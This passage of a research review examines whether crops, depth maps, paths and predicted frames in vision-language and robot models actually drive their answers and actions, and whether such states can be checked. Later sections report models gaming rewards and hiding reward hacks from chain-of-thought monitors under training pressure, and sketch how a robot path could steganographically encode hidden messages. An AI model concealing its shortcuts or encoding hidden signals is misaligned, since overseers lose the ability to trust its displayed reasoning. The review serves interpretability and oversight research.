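Wang and colleagues called an attempt "calibrated" if the model was not already nearly certain, at least one crop moved it towards the correct answer, and it stopped requesting crops in good time. Only 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts qualified, yet they accounted for all of its net gain from cropping. This is partly true by definition, since calibrated attempts had to include a crop that favoured the correct answer. The size of the other groups is more informative. In 72.8% of DeepEyes's attempts, either the model was nearly certain before the first crop or no crop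 helped. Across the models, in about 58% of these attempts, the model had already committed to its final answer in the text before the crop, compared with about 28% of calibrated ones.

### Altering the text and the crops separately

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, had already compared how much crops and the text around them influence a model's answer. They took finished reasoning from DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, changed only the text or only the crops, and had the model answer again. On V\*, inserting mistakes into the text lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 13.1 points, while using crops from the wrong place lowered it by 1.0. For Pixel Reasoner, the drops were 8.2 and 1.6 points. The drops from changing the crops were not statistically significant for either model.

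This design could understate the role of the crops. If a model is given a crop and writes "the glove is leather", that sentence stays when the researchers replace the crop, so the model can still use information from the original crop. But Wang and colleagues let the models write new text after each random crop, and they also found almost no effect for DeepEyes and only a small one for Pixel Reasoner. The conclusion that the crops hardly matter seems well supported for these two models.

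Liu and colleagues then tested whether the crops contained enough information to justify the answers by giving GPT-4o only the crops and the question. GPT-4o answered 59.4% of questions correctly with DeepEyes's crops and 41.0% with Pixel Reasoner's, whereas the models themselves had answered 89.0% and 87.4% correctly. Human judges found the crops sufficient at similar rates to GPT-4o's. The models must have taken much of the information they used from elsewhere, most obviously from the original image.

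DeepEyes's crops were sufficient to answer 85.4% of questions about one object's attributes but only 19.4% of questions about how objects were positioned. An insufficient crop can still be reasonable. To tell which side of a dog a bicycle is on, a model may enlarge the bicycle and take the dog's position from the full image. But a person who saw only the crop would miss part of the basis for the answer.

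Guo and colleagues separated a request from its result in another way, by editing finished attempts from two models that write small programs to process images. For DeepEyesV2, keeping the program and blanking its result preserved the original pattern of right and wrong answers better than keeping the result and deleting the program. On real-world images, agreement with the original pattern was 90.0% with only the program kept and 82.8% with only the result kept, which is about the same as with no tools at all (82.9%). For the other model, Thyme, the two edits made almost no difference on these images.

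They also found that tool-free models solved 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those Thyme solved with tools. These figures are evidence about how useful the tools are. The counting method slightly favours the sceptics, because a problem counted if either of two tool-free models solved it.

### Puzzles that take several moves

Most of these questions are about a scene as it is. *MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing planning, with five kinds of puzzle that people tend to solve by imagining changes. For example, the solver must get a red car out of a crowded car park by moving the vehicles in its way (Rush Hour), or restore a scrambled photograph by sliding its tiles (Sliding Puzzle). Each kind of puzzle has five levels, which require from one step to five.

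Generating pictures while reasoning did not reliably help. On Rush Hour, versions of Gemini that generated images usually did worse than versions that only wrote text. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the image with a list of coordinates, sizes and permitted directions, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved Rush Hour about as well as people who saw the puzzle, so the logic was not the difficulty.

The researchers then replaced the models' own pictures with correct ones that showed each stage of the solution. A solver could in principle find every move by comparing one picture with the next. The image-generating models improved, but more on some puzzles than on others. They did very well at choosing shapes to fill an outline. At folding puzzles they only caught up with the text-only versions, and at the two planning puzzles they still did not reliably beat random moves. So bad drawing explains only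 part of the failure, because the models also had trouble finding the correct move from correct pictures.

GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which write only text, gained considerably more from the same correct pictures, so this limit doesn't apply to all models. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows that a network can generate pictures and still be poor at using them.

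A drawn plan can also contradict a written one. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that writes moves through a maze and then draws a different path, which passes through walls. After processing the drawing, the model writes that the path reaches the goal without hitting any walls. A person could easily see the mistake, so the drawing is useful for catching bad plans even though the model missed this one.

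Li and colleagues trained the model BAGEL to handle such mistakes. They put corrupted pictures into worked solutions, with text that identified the error. Each solution then either continued without using the picture or replaced it with a redrawn one. They also rewarded the model for drawings that matched its instructions. Accuracy rose from 10.1% to 70.6% on mazes and from 16.7% to 50.0% on Sokoban. The original model had no special training on these puzzles, so ordinary practice on them probably accounts for part of the gain.

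### Hiding part of the original image during training

If models don't use the pictures they make because the original image is enough to answer the question, developers can make the original less complete. Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) did this with BAGEL in *How and What to Imagine?*. The model receives two photographs of a room taken from different positions, draws a panorama that combines them, and answers a question about the layout. After ordinary training, accuracy barely changed when the researchers let the model draw the panorama but prevented it from using the panorama to answer.

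Their remedy, View Dropout, hides half of one photograph from the part of the model that produces the answer, while the part that draws the panorama still sees both photographs in full. During training, the missing half can reach the answer only through the panorama. The panorama became more influential as a result, and blocking it after training noticeably reduced accuracy on three of four benchmarks of real scenes. It also became slightly more useful, with average accuracy on real scenes rising from 37.6% to 40.0%.

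Rewarding better pictures had a weaker effect on dependence. Liu and colleagues trained a model to choose small crops from which another model could answer the question. On V\*, 75.9% of its crops were sufficient for this, compared with 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner. Its answers still depended little on the crops, since replacing them lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points.

### From answers to plans

The distinction between usefulness and dependence applies to robots and other models that reason through geometry. For example, Ψ-0.6 gives better answers with camera poses, which is evidence that the poses are useful but not that the answers depend on them.

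The percentages apply less well to robots. A robot's hand can move slightly towards a false target and still grasp the cup, so its success rate could stay the same even if it depends on the picture. *See2Think* includes robot tasks, but no model scored above 4% on the manipulation problems in any setting, which is too low to detect an effect.

The pictures also differ in what we can learn from them. A predicted path can be false or irrelevant, but a crop can only be irrelevant because it is a real part of the scene. In *See2Think*, a separate editor makes the drawings. If it circles the wrong object, the model may have chosen the wrong object or the editor may have misplaced the circle, and a person has to read the instruction to the editor to find out which. MolmoAct has no separate editor, because the same network produces the depth map, the path and the action.

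The planning puzzles are the closest match to the robot case, since a picture of the next state in Rush Hour serves much the same purpose as a robot's predicted frame. The image-generating models often chose bad moves even when their context contained a correct sequence of these pictures. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar failure in their humanoid robot, which could predict a video of the right grasp and still move wrongly.

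## Does the model need the state, and does the state carry the whole reason?

Intermediate states, such as written reasoning or an imagined future, are slow to produce, so developers have a practical reason to find out whether a robot needs them. If the robot acts just as well without a state, that state can't be essential to how it plans. Even if the robot does need the state, the state may show people only part of the reason for an action.

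### Why writing out the reasoning helps a robot

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) studied embodied chain-of-thought. Before each action, the robot writes out a plan, the current subtask, the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and objects. They considered three explanations for why this improves performance. First, learning to write the reasoning might teach the network to represent what matters for acting. Second, seeing the reasoning during training might make learning easier, because going from "move left" to an action is simpler than going from an image to an action. Third, the extra tokens might give the network more computation.

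They designed a training recipe to isolate each explanation and compared it with ordinary training on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks.

| Recipe | Explanation it tests | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to write reasoning first, then learn to act | Better representations | +5.4% |
| Learn both at once, from separate examples | Better representations | +1.9% |
| See the reasoning in training but never learn to write it | Easier learning | +2.9% |
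| Put meaningless tokens before each action | More computation | −3.8% |

Another training method, reasoning dropout, trains the model on reasoning followed by an action but leaves the reasoning out of some examples. After training, the robot can act with or without reasoning first. Without reasoning, it succeeded in 89.4% of LIBERO-90 tasks, compared with 90.8% for a robot that always reasoned first. The robot therefore kept most of the benefit even when it produced no reasoning before acting.

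Switching the reasoning back on did help on real robots with more varied tasks. Without it, the robots more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning for LIBERO-90 varies so little that the network can memorise it. The result for meaningless tokens comes from a model with about a billion parameters, so it may not hold for larger ones.

These recipes changed both the training examples and the robot's access to its reasoning. Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, isolated the effect of access by training two policies on identical sequences of observations, reasoning and actions. One policy's action network could read the reasoning the model had just written, while a mask hid it from the other's. They also trained a third policy without any reasoning.

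| Policy | LIBERO-Plus | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning in training | 67.6% | 46.4% |
| Action network reads the reasoning | 73.5% | 52.3% |
| Action network can't read the reasoning | 72.9% | 52.5% |

Nearly all of the gain came from learning to write the reasoning, and having the action network read it added almost nothing. This makes sense, because the model writes the text from the same observation the action network already receives. On LIBERO, skipping the text cut the time before each action from 495 to 147 milliseconds.

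These policies were trained separately, so the result doesn't show that the one with access ignores its text. But better performance after training on reasoning is not evidence that the trained robot uses the text it writes to choose its actions.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a masked policy could still write its reasoning for people to read while the robot is moving. This text would be post hoc, but it might often be accurate because it would come from the same network and the same observation as the action.

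Tasks that require memory are different. In one, the robot needs a written record because it must press a button a certain number of times, and the camera image doesn't show how many presses it has already made. The two policies with reasoning kept a list of completed steps, and both could read the earlier entries. The success rate was 73.3% for the policy that could also read the latest entry and 74.3% for the other. The policy with no reasoning and no list succeeded in 7.7% of trials. It also lacked the reasoning training, but it did as well as the others on the benchmark's other three tasks, so the missing list probably explains the gap.

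### Which fields of the reasoning help

A robot's reasoning often mixes sentences with coordinates, so researchers can compare the two within one model. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested each part of the reasoning separately on VLABench, a difficult set of simulated tasks. Without reasoning, the model succeeded at 19.0% of them.

| Field added | Form | Change in success, in points |
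|---|---|---|
| Goal | Text | −1.2 |
| Plan | Text | −0.8 |
| Subtask | Text | −0.6 |
| Explanation | Text | −1.0 |
| Movement of the hand | Text | +4.1 |
| Gripper position | Coordinates | −0.7 |
| Boxes around objects | Coordinates | −1.4 |
| Path of the hand across the image | Coordinates | +4.8 |

Drops of about a point may be noise, but the two gains stand out. One of the fields that helped is text and the other is geometric, so a field's usefulness apparently depends on how closely it describes the coming movement. The fields that explain why the robot is moving did not help on their own, though they seemed to help in combination. All eight fields together added 8.2 points.

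The two useful fields are also the closest to the action itself. A sentence such as "move left and down" summarises the movement the model must output next. The field that helps performance most may therefore be the least useful for explaining why the model makes that movement.

Geometric fields can also lower success. In the model's first round of training, on a large set of real recordings, automatic detectors supplied the coordinates, which sometimes jumped between nearly identical frames. Gripper positions then lowered success by 5.6 points and object boxes by 6.1. Reasoning dropout reduced these declines to 0.8 and 1.0 points. The final model, ERVLA, writes no reasoning when it acts, yet it succeeded in 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus trials, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning.

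Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measured when in the reasoning a robot's action takes shape. Their robot first restates the task and writes a plan, a subtask and a movement, and later adds visual details such as the objects it detects. They stopped it after i steps, made it act immediately, and compared that action A(i) with the action A it chose after finishing:

AF(i) = ‖A(i) − A‖

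The distance is the sum of the absolute differences across all parts of the action. Duan and colleagues call this distance action faithfulness because a large value suggests that the action depends on the steps still to come.

When the robot had written no reasoning, its action was already a short distance from the final one, probably because its base model, OpenVLA, had learned to act without reasoning. This makes the larger distances later in the trace hard to interpret. If the action starts near its final value, moves away halfway through the reasoning and then returns, stopping halfway may have disrupted the robot whether or not it needed the missing steps.

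The measure also does not isolate a single field, because each distance reflects everything the robot has not yet written. A fair comparison of the plan with the object positions would change one and keep the other fixed.

Fast ECoT saves time by reusing old reasoning. On average, only 8.4% of the plan text changes from one moment to the next. In the fastest version, the robot acts while its reasoning updates in the background, which reduced the delay per action from about 5 seconds to 0.7. Its success rate in simulation was 77.5%, compared with 70.3% for the original. But someone reading this robot's reasoning may see text that is already out of date. Duan and colleagues also found that its actions generally depended less on the text.

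### Whether a robot has to imagine the future

The same question applies to the frames that world-action models predict. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model to predict video but removed the prediction when the robot acted. The model succeeded in 91.8% of trials on RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks. Versions that generated future frames while acting succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3%, and a version that never learned to predict video succeeded in 83.8%. Yuan and colleagues suggested that video prediction helps mainly by improving what the network learns in training.

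Their tests stayed fairly close to the training conditions. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison under harder conditions. Both policies had the same video model, data and amount of training.

| Test | Generates the future | Skips the future |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed conditions (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72% | 53.75% |
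| Only ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, no training data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, after training on video without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The two policies perform almost equally on familiar tasks but very differently on unfamiliar ones. Tang and colleagues also found that reading the predicted future helped their models mainly in changed conditions. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap after training on varied recordings of real robots. On simulated tasks the robots had not seen, the Fast-WAM design succeeded in 9.2% of trials, while a policy that generated the future succeeded in 96.7%. On a physical robot, the success rates were 13.3% and 80.0%.

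So a robot that faces something new seems to need a prediction of the future, but not a picture of it. Zhou and colleagues stopped the video model's ten-step denoising early and found that almost all the benefit came from the first step, when the future frames are still pure noise. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points in any of four tests.

The action network was therefore using activity from the start of the video model's prediction, before there was anything to see. That activity still mattered a great deal, because success on new tasks fell by 87.4 points when the researchers trained a version with zeros in place of the noise.

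Zhou and colleagues then built a policy that always stops generating video after one step. It succeeded in 79.5% of LIBERO-Plus trials, compared with 67.7% for the policy that finished its video. They suggest that an unusual scene degrades the frames a model generates, which isn't a problem while the video is still noise. *iWAM* also runs its video model only once, without producing a frame, and succeeded in 93.3% of the unseen simulated tasks.

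On LIBERO-Plus, hiding the written reasoning lowered the score of Lu and colleagues' policy by 0.6 points, while removing the predicted future lowered the score of Zhou and colleagues' policy by 14. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, and Zhou and colleagues tested only one video model. Still, these results favour the idea that robots plan through predictions of the physical world. They also suggest that those predictions will be hard to watch, because the robot gets the information it needs before the picture is generated.

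### The move to latent reasoning

Some developers now train robots to reason in latent vectors from the start. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) replaces predicted frames with a short sequence of latent actions, on the grounds that Fast-WAM has no explicit representation of how the task should progress. *MIRTH* (2026) places a few learned reasoning tokens between the observation and the action and trains them to carry information about both. Nobody has to label these tokens, but they also contain no text that a person could check.

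Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, ask what could serve robots as language serves people. Their model produces a series of latent "thoughts" before a sequence of actions. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right actions from the same thoughts, so they can't be a code that only the original copy can use. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, layouts and instructions, their model's average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5.

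The design also removes some routes by which individual parts of the action could bypass the thoughts, although the action network still receives the camera images and the instruction. In that respect, the action is tied more tightly to the reasoning than it is in many robots with readable reasoning. But a person can't read the thoughts, even though another copy of the network can use them, so inspectors would have to rely on probes and interventions. The thoughts also add to the model's opaque serial depth.

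### How a state can carry more than its label

Suppose that a robot does depend on a readable state, and that no bypass exists. People could still misunderstand the robot if the state carried information besides its stated meaning. Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. As *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes them, one network f labels an input x with concepts c that people have defined, and a second network g predicts the answer y from those labels:

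c = f(x), y = g(c)

For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be "red wings" and "curved beak", and the answer would be the species. This strict design has no bypass, so the concepts ought to contain the model's whole reason for its answer.

Intermediate states often contain more information than their labels suggest. In an example from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a model must classify a handwritten digit as odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". The data contain no 4s or 5s, so the correct label for both concepts is always "no", which reveals nothing about the answer. But the network that predicts the concepts outputs probabilities. It might give an 8 a 3% chance of being a 4 and a 1% chance of being a 5, and give a 7 the reverse. A second network can learn to use these small differences to answer correctly. A person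 looking at the concepts would see only that the digit is almost certainly neither a 4 nor a 5, which doesn't explain the answer.

This is called information leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c)

where ĉ stands for the probabilities and c for the plain yes-or-no labels. The expression gives the information that the probabilities contain about the answer beyond what the labels already reveal. If the digits are half odd and half even, and the probabilities settle the answer completely, the leakage is one bit, and the labels themselves contribute nothing.

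A concept can also leak information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that this may help a model correct its own errors, so leakage isn't always a defect for developers, but it is one for inspection. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage makes concepts harder to interpret and intervene on. A person who corrects a concept may also erase the leaked information.

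The obvious remedy is to round every probability to yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* holds that this makes leakage impossible, provided that the first network learns the concepts independently of the final task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take. Independent training seems to be what matters, because two networks that learn together could use "red wings: yes" to signal something other than red wings, and rounding would not prevent this.

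Images offer far more room for hidden information. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu and Zhmoginov, 2017) studies a system that translates an image into another style and back again. Training rewards the system for recovering the original, which is hard if the translated image omits some detail. Although nobody designed it to, the system learned to hide the missing detail in the translated image as a faint, high-frequency pattern that people can barely see.

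### Could a depth map or a path do the same?

A path could carry a hidden message. MolmoAct's path contains up to ten whole-number coordinates. A robot could use an even first coordinate to mean "grip gently" and an odd one to mean "grip firmly", and the difference would move one point by about a pixel, too little for anyone to notice. If each of ten coordinates carried one such bit, the path could encode 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages and still show a sensible route to the cup.

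An intervention could then give a misleading result. If a researcher replaced the robot's path with a hand-drawn one, the robot might crush the cup because the new path scrambled the hidden code. The researcher could mistake this for evidence that the robot depended on the route.

MolmoAct's training does little to encourage such a code, because the depth and path tokens are discrete, like rounded concepts, and the model learns them by copying labels that the developers prepared in advance. Neither the concept studies nor the work on image translation shows that robot models encode hidden information in this way. The risk would be greater if developers rewarded a robot for succeeding at its task without specifying which tokens it should produce.

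Leakage is more plausible in designs where the action network reads internal activity instead of the displayed tokens. In MolmoAct2-Think, the layers behind each depth code have also processed the image and the instruction, so the action network may receive much more information than the code a person sees. Shi and colleagues found signs of this in π0.5, where the image tokens apparently also carried the instruction.

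Developers can reduce the problem by removing the detail that could hide a message. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) did this for the image-translation system with a filter that removes high-frequency patterns. The filtered images were also more useful for training another network to find cell nuclei. For a robot's path, developers could round each coordinate to the nearest multiple of eight, which would destroy the odd-or-even code but make the path less precise.

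### What closing the bypass would cost

Even a state with no leakage would not contain the whole reason if the model also had a bypass. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats a bypass as another direct route for task information to reach the answer. Removing the bypass would limit the robot to what the displayed state can express.

A robot that received only MolmoAct's path would have too little information for almost any task. Concept models have the same problem, since their accuracy depends on whether the chosen concepts are rich enough. A poor set of concepts also makes leakage more likely, because the network can improve its results only by encoding the missing information in the concepts it has. Closing the bypass, which researchers can find in the design, could therefore lead the model to carry the same information through a hidden route.

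Greater dependence on the state can also make a robot worse at its task, as Xie and colleagues found with waypoints. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* describes a similar weakness in models that write reasoning and then actions as one sequence. Adding more reasoning data to their early training eventually made them worse, by up to 3.6 points on VLABench, which the researchers attribute to reasoning errors that carried over into the actions.

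But closing a route doesn't always hurt performance. In ERVLA, the developers stopped the action network from reading certain tokens that are used only to train the model to predict actions. Success rose from 84.7% to 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus and from 47.2% to 53.2% on VLABench. The action network could still read the images and the instruction, so this is evidence about closing one narrow shortcut, not about a full bottleneck.

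Developers could also add height, wrist angle, grip force and expected contact to the state. The robot would then lose less when they closed the bypass, and people could see more of what it was about to do. But if developers kept adding detail, the state would eventually become a complete description of the action and would no longer explain why the robot had chosen that action over another.

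## Can the state be checked against the world, and does training spoil it?

People can check whether a geometric state is true by measuring the scene, however the robot uses that state. This is an advantage over written reasons, though people can check some written claims too. If a model writes that the left jar contains decaf, they can read the label. But if it writes that it took the left jar because it contains decaf, that is a claim about why the model acted, which they can't check by examining the kitchen.

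Geometric states also constrain each other. When a camera slides past a table where nothing moves, the distance to each object and the movement of the camera together determine how far the object shifts in the image. If a depth map, a camera pose and a flow field are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can notice this before the robot moves. Later, the robot's camera takes a real picture, which can be compared with the predicted one.

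### One check in numbers

Aw and colleagues suggest a way to check the camera movement that a model infers from two views. The model generates the second view from the first view and the inferred movement. If the inferred movement is right, the generated view should match the real one.

Suppose the images are 256 by 256 pixels and the camera has a focal length of 200 pixels. If the camera slides sideways by a distance t, a point at distance Z shifts across the image by

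shift = 200 × t / Z

pixels. The camera really moved 20 cm, but the model infers 25 cm and then draws exactly what a camera would see after moving 25 cm.

| Point | Distance | Real shift | Shift in the generated view | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2 m | 20 pixels | 25 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Wall | 4 m | 10 pixels | 12.5 pixels | 2.5 pixels |

Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCycle*, use a measure that suits this check. They find N matching points in two frames that should be identical, average the distances between them, and divide by the image's height plus its width:

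d = (1 / (N(H + W))) Σ ‖p(n) − q(n)‖

Here p(n) and q(n) are the positions of point n in the two frames. For the cup and the wall, d = 7.5 / (2 × 512) ≈ 0.007, or an average error of 3.75 pixels. A perfect round trip would give d = 0. A network also makes mistakes when it draws, so a failed check doesn't show whether the error came from the estimate or the drawing.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the states are true either. Suppose the model also overestimates every distance by 25%, placing the cup at 2.5 metres and the wall at 5. The predicted shifts are then 200 × 0.25 / 2.5 = 20 pixels and 200 × 0.25 / 5 = 10 pixels, exactly as in the real images. The depth map and camera movement are consistent with the images even though every distance is wrong. One measured length would expose the mistake. For instance, a robot with a camera on its arm can calculate from its joint angles that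 the camera moved 20 cm rather than 25 cm.

A round trip can also miss an error because the same network writes the number and draws the view from it. If a model always wrote "25" for a movement of 20 cm, and always drew a movement of 20 cm when it read "25", the generated view would be perfect. The network could still use the number, but it would no longer give anyone else the correct distance in centimetres.

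Evidence helps with both problems if it is really independent. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a robot with a separate safety layer that evaluates each action before the robot acts. If a pallet blocks the camera that both the robot's model and the safety layer rely on, the safety layer may confirm the model's mistake.

### Consistency as a training reward

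Since these checks need no human labels, developers could use them to train a model. Aw and colleagues propose "physical verifiers", which would score a model's intermediate reasoning by how well it fits the structure of the world. They also suggest rewarding a model for geometric states that help it predict later video frames. They haven't tested either idea on Ψ-0.6, but other teams have tried similar rewards, mostly on models that generate video.

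*Distilling Dense Trajectory Teachers For Large-Motion Video World Models* (2026) describes the usual method. A separate, frozen network estimates the depth and camera pose of every frame in a generated video. A program uses these estimates to place the pixels of one frame in three-dimensional space, projects them into another frame, and compares the result with that frame. The difference is the reprojection error, and a smaller error gives a larger reward. The paper adds a second reward for following the requested camera path.

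Other versions differ in what they compare. *VIGOR* (2026) measures the error only at selected points, to avoid distracting parts of the image. *VGGRPO* (2026) compares depth maps and also rewards smooth camera movement. *GeoFlow* (2026) rewards motion that a coherent three-dimensional scene could explain. The gains can be small, as in *IC-World* (2025), where a geometry reward raised one consistency score from 0.7180 to 0.7270.

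Gu and colleagues found a check that doesn't require depth estimates. If a camera moves forward and turns, then reverses those movements, it must end up where it started. Nobody knows what the generated video should show in the middle, but each frame on the way back should match the corresponding frame on the way out. The reward is highest when the difference d is zero for every pair of frames.

In videos of 125 frames, this training reduced the average mismatch between pairs to 0.019, compared with 0.057 for the original model and 0.034 for a competing model trained with rewards for individual clips. The researchers used one program to match points during training and another to evaluate the results, so the improvement didn't come merely from exploiting errors in the training program. The model's accuracy in following commands for combined movements, such as going forward while turning,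 also rose from 13.6% to 55.3%.

This check can miss failures to follow commands, as the results for longer videos show. Over 381 frames, the mismatch between the last frame and the first fell from 0.302 to 0.163, but accuracy in following commands rose only from 7.3% to 9.5%. The model got much better at returning to its starting point but still mostly failed to make the requested movements. A model that repeated the first frame regardless of the commands would score perfectly on consistency. Gu and colleagues therefore added separate rewards for following commands and for picture quality. They also varied the length of the trips so that the model couldn't memorise when to turn back.

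Reprojection error has a similar loophole. *WorldAlign* (2026) notes that a video generator can reduce the error by barely moving the camera, without producing a consistent scene, and adds a penalty for too little movement. *LoGo* (2026) reports a loophole that a model did use. Rewarding consistency in small regions of the video improved the geometry but also made the pictures blurrier and greyer, because blurred edges reduce errors in depth and greyer colours reduce errors in colour. Averaging the error over the whole video made the reward more robust, and combining the small-region and whole-video rewards kept most of the benefits of each.

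A reward can require truth as well as agreement. In *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), a model answers the same question about an image and a rotated copy, and earns a bonus for matching answers only if they are correct. A physical verifier could likewise reward agreement between depth and camera movement only when a sensor confirmed at least one of them. The model that overestimates everything by 25% would then get no bonus.

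Most of these systems are video generators, and the geometry comes from a separate program that analyses the finished video. No robot acts on that geometry. The experiments therefore support the claim that consistency rewards can improve geometry, but they don't show whether a planner trained this way would use its geometry to choose actions.

### When every check passes

Suppose a robot has to fetch the decaf from a shelf with two jars that differ only in their labels. It displays a depth map, a path to the left jar, and a predicted picture of that jar in its hand. A laser scanner confirms the distances to within a centimetre, and the round trip between two camera views succeeds. The hand then follows the path, and the final photograph matches the prediction. The left jar holds the decaf, so the robot has also done what its user wanted.

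There are at least two possible reasons for the model's choice of the left jar. It may have read the label, or it may have learned to take the left jar because the decaf was on the left in its training recordings. The depth map, the path and the predicted picture would be the same in both cases, and every check would give the same result.

The next day, somebody swaps the jars. If the robot goes by position, it displays an accurate depth map and path to the left jar, correctly predicts that it will be holding that jar, and passes every geometric check again, but it brings its user ordinary coffee. A person might notice the wrong label in the predicted picture, but they still wouldn't know whether the robot had misread the label or never used it. The *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* tests showed that robots do make choices out of habit like this.

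The example shows that a state can be true without being explanatory. A state explains a decision only if the decision depended on it and its content accounts for the choice. It can also explain one part of an action and not another. If the robot used its depth map to judge how far to reach, the map explains why the hand stopped where it did, but not why it went to the left jar.

More sensors wouldn't change this. A better laser would measure the distance to the jar more precisely, but the distance is the same whichever reason the robot had.

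### Google's accidental penalty

If people reward or penalise a model for its displayed reasoning during training, it may learn to change what it displays without changing its behaviour. There is good evidence that this happens with text.

In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI found that GPT-4o could detect a stronger model's reward hacking by reading its chain-of-thought. Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. OpenAI then used the monitor in training, reducing the model's reward when its reasoning revealed a hack. Light training of this kind produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but under enough pressure, models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

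Google later did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google examined what had happened in a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

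| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model discussed shortcuts much less, but it didn't take fewer. Suppose it took 100 at the start, and the 26% rise in suspicious features means it took 126 at the end. The number it took silently would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted the telltale words would have suggested that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter.

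In a comparable run where training had no access to the model's thoughts, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change, not ordinary training. The run was small, and the estimate of how many shortcuts the model took is indirect. Nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its written reasoning at the end, so that reasoning had become less reliable but not useless.

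### Could a depth map or a path drift in the same way?

Developers could easily create the same pressure on geometric states. Suppose they penalise a robot whenever its displayed path passes within 30 cm of a person. The robot can avoid the penalty by moving its hand further from people, or by displaying a path further from them and moving as before.

Geometric states are easier to check than stated reasoning because sensors can measure what they depict. Joint sensors record where the hand went, so a single run could expose a path that the robot displayed but didn't follow. Sensors would also expose a false depth map. When a model omits a shortcut from its stated reasoning, there is no such record to compare the reasoning against, although people can still find the shortcut in the model's work. If the displayed states remain true but the robot gradually stops using them, the change is much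 harder to detect.

A consistency reward can encourage private codes, because a model can pass a round trip as long as it understands its own output. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* describes the clearest precedent, in which training for a successful round trip led an image-translation system to hide details in its pictures. A camera pose of eight whole numbers has little room for a hidden message, while a depth map with hundreds of codes has much more. Using a separate program for the return trip would reduce the risk, because it would interpret the numbers by their public meaning.

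A reward for usefulness doesn't require the state to be true. If developers used such a reward to train the contents of the states, a depth map could drift from the real distances whenever a distorted map helped the model answer. The reward for Ψ-0.6 trains only the choice of states, which limits this danger.

Rewarding useful descriptions doesn't necessarily make a model rely on the right evidence either. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) studies models that take in both sound and images and may use the images to answer a question about the sound. The researchers tried six kinds of reinforcement learning to remove this shortcut, and none of them did. In four of the six, a judge scored the model's own description of its input, and one of those four based the score on how much the description improved the judge's answer. That reward closely resembles the one for Ψ-0.6, though the study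 involved no depth maps or paths.

Rewarding only the final result can also weaken the connection. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) found that this training made models more accurate on questions about images and video, but made their written reasoning agree less often with their answers. The researchers then rewarded models for reaching the same correct answer from the same reasoning after the answer options were shuffled. This restored the agreement and raised average accuracy by a further 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics questions.

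There seems to be no direct evidence of drift in the geometric states that a robot uses to plan. Nobody appears to have trained a robot with a penalty or a consistency reward on its depth maps or paths and measured how much its actions depended on them before and after. *LoGo* shows that a model can exploit a geometric reward, but that model degraded the pictures and had no decision to conceal. Liu and colleagues come closer. Their training for better crops made the crops more informative, but the answers still depended on them very little.

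Supervision from sensors would keep training from changing what a state means. If a model is rewarded for matching its depth map to a laser scanner's readings, it loses reward when it uses the map to encode something other than depth, unless the changes are smaller than the scanner's error. But this reward doesn't depend on whether the model uses the map to choose its actions.

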